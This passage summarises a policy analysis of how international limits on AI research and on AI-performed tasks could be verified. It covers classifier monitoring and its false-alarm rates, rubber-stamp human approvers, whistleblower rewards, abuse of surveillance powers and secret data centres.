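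Research on better methods can be very hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations used in two leading models of 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide, and no known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. However, researchers often need much larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at full scale, and they must train a large model to exploit it. Inspectors at known data centres could search the code for each large training run for unfamiliar methods.

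A task limit would require inspectors to know what people use AI for. One measure is to have automatic classifiers read all of a model's inputs and outputs, including its use of tools. AI companies already use classifiers to detect banned uses, but it would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the classifiers cover every use. People could also disguise their requests. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly every group of chips.

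Even with a good classifier, false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose one request in 100,000 breaks the rule, and a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. Out of a billion requests, it would flag 9,500 violations and about a million permitted requests, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

Unlike a ban on a particular kind of research, a task limit also has the difficulty that whether a task can be checked depends on who is checking it. A specialist in number theory may be able to judge a proof that a novice cannot, but both would send the classifier the same request. Governments could avoid this by banning AI from specific jobs, such as directing a company or deciding whether to release a new AI system. Such a list would be easier to enforce, though it would leave out many tasks that people cannot check and might include some decisions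 that they can.

A company could evade even a clear list by appointing a person who approves whatever the AI recommends. Its records would show a human decision every time. Comprehension audits could expose this, because a nominal chief executive would have to explain, without asking the AI, why she closed a factory. Full-time inspectors inside AI companies could also help, like the resident inspectors the United States has kept at its nuclear power plants since 1978.

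Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find secret projects. Probably tens of thousands of people are able to advance the most capable AI, so most large projects would have to recruit from a fairly small group. Governments could pay informants, as the American financial regulator does. It offers them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also expects that making such research a crime would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its former level, but calls this estimate speculative.

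The more intrusive measures would be open to abuse. A government that could read every request to an AI system could use that power against political opponents or to suppress legitimate research. This is a stronger objection to a task limit than to a cap on large training runs, because inspectors can review a training run without reading what millions of people ask.

A secret data centre would be the hardest violation to detect. Today a state that built one would also need human experts, any of whom might reveal it. If AI systems become able to do AI research by themselves, the state will need only the chips and a copy of a capable model. Inspectors would then lose their best source of information about secret projects, so either limit would be easier to verify if governments agreed on it before then.
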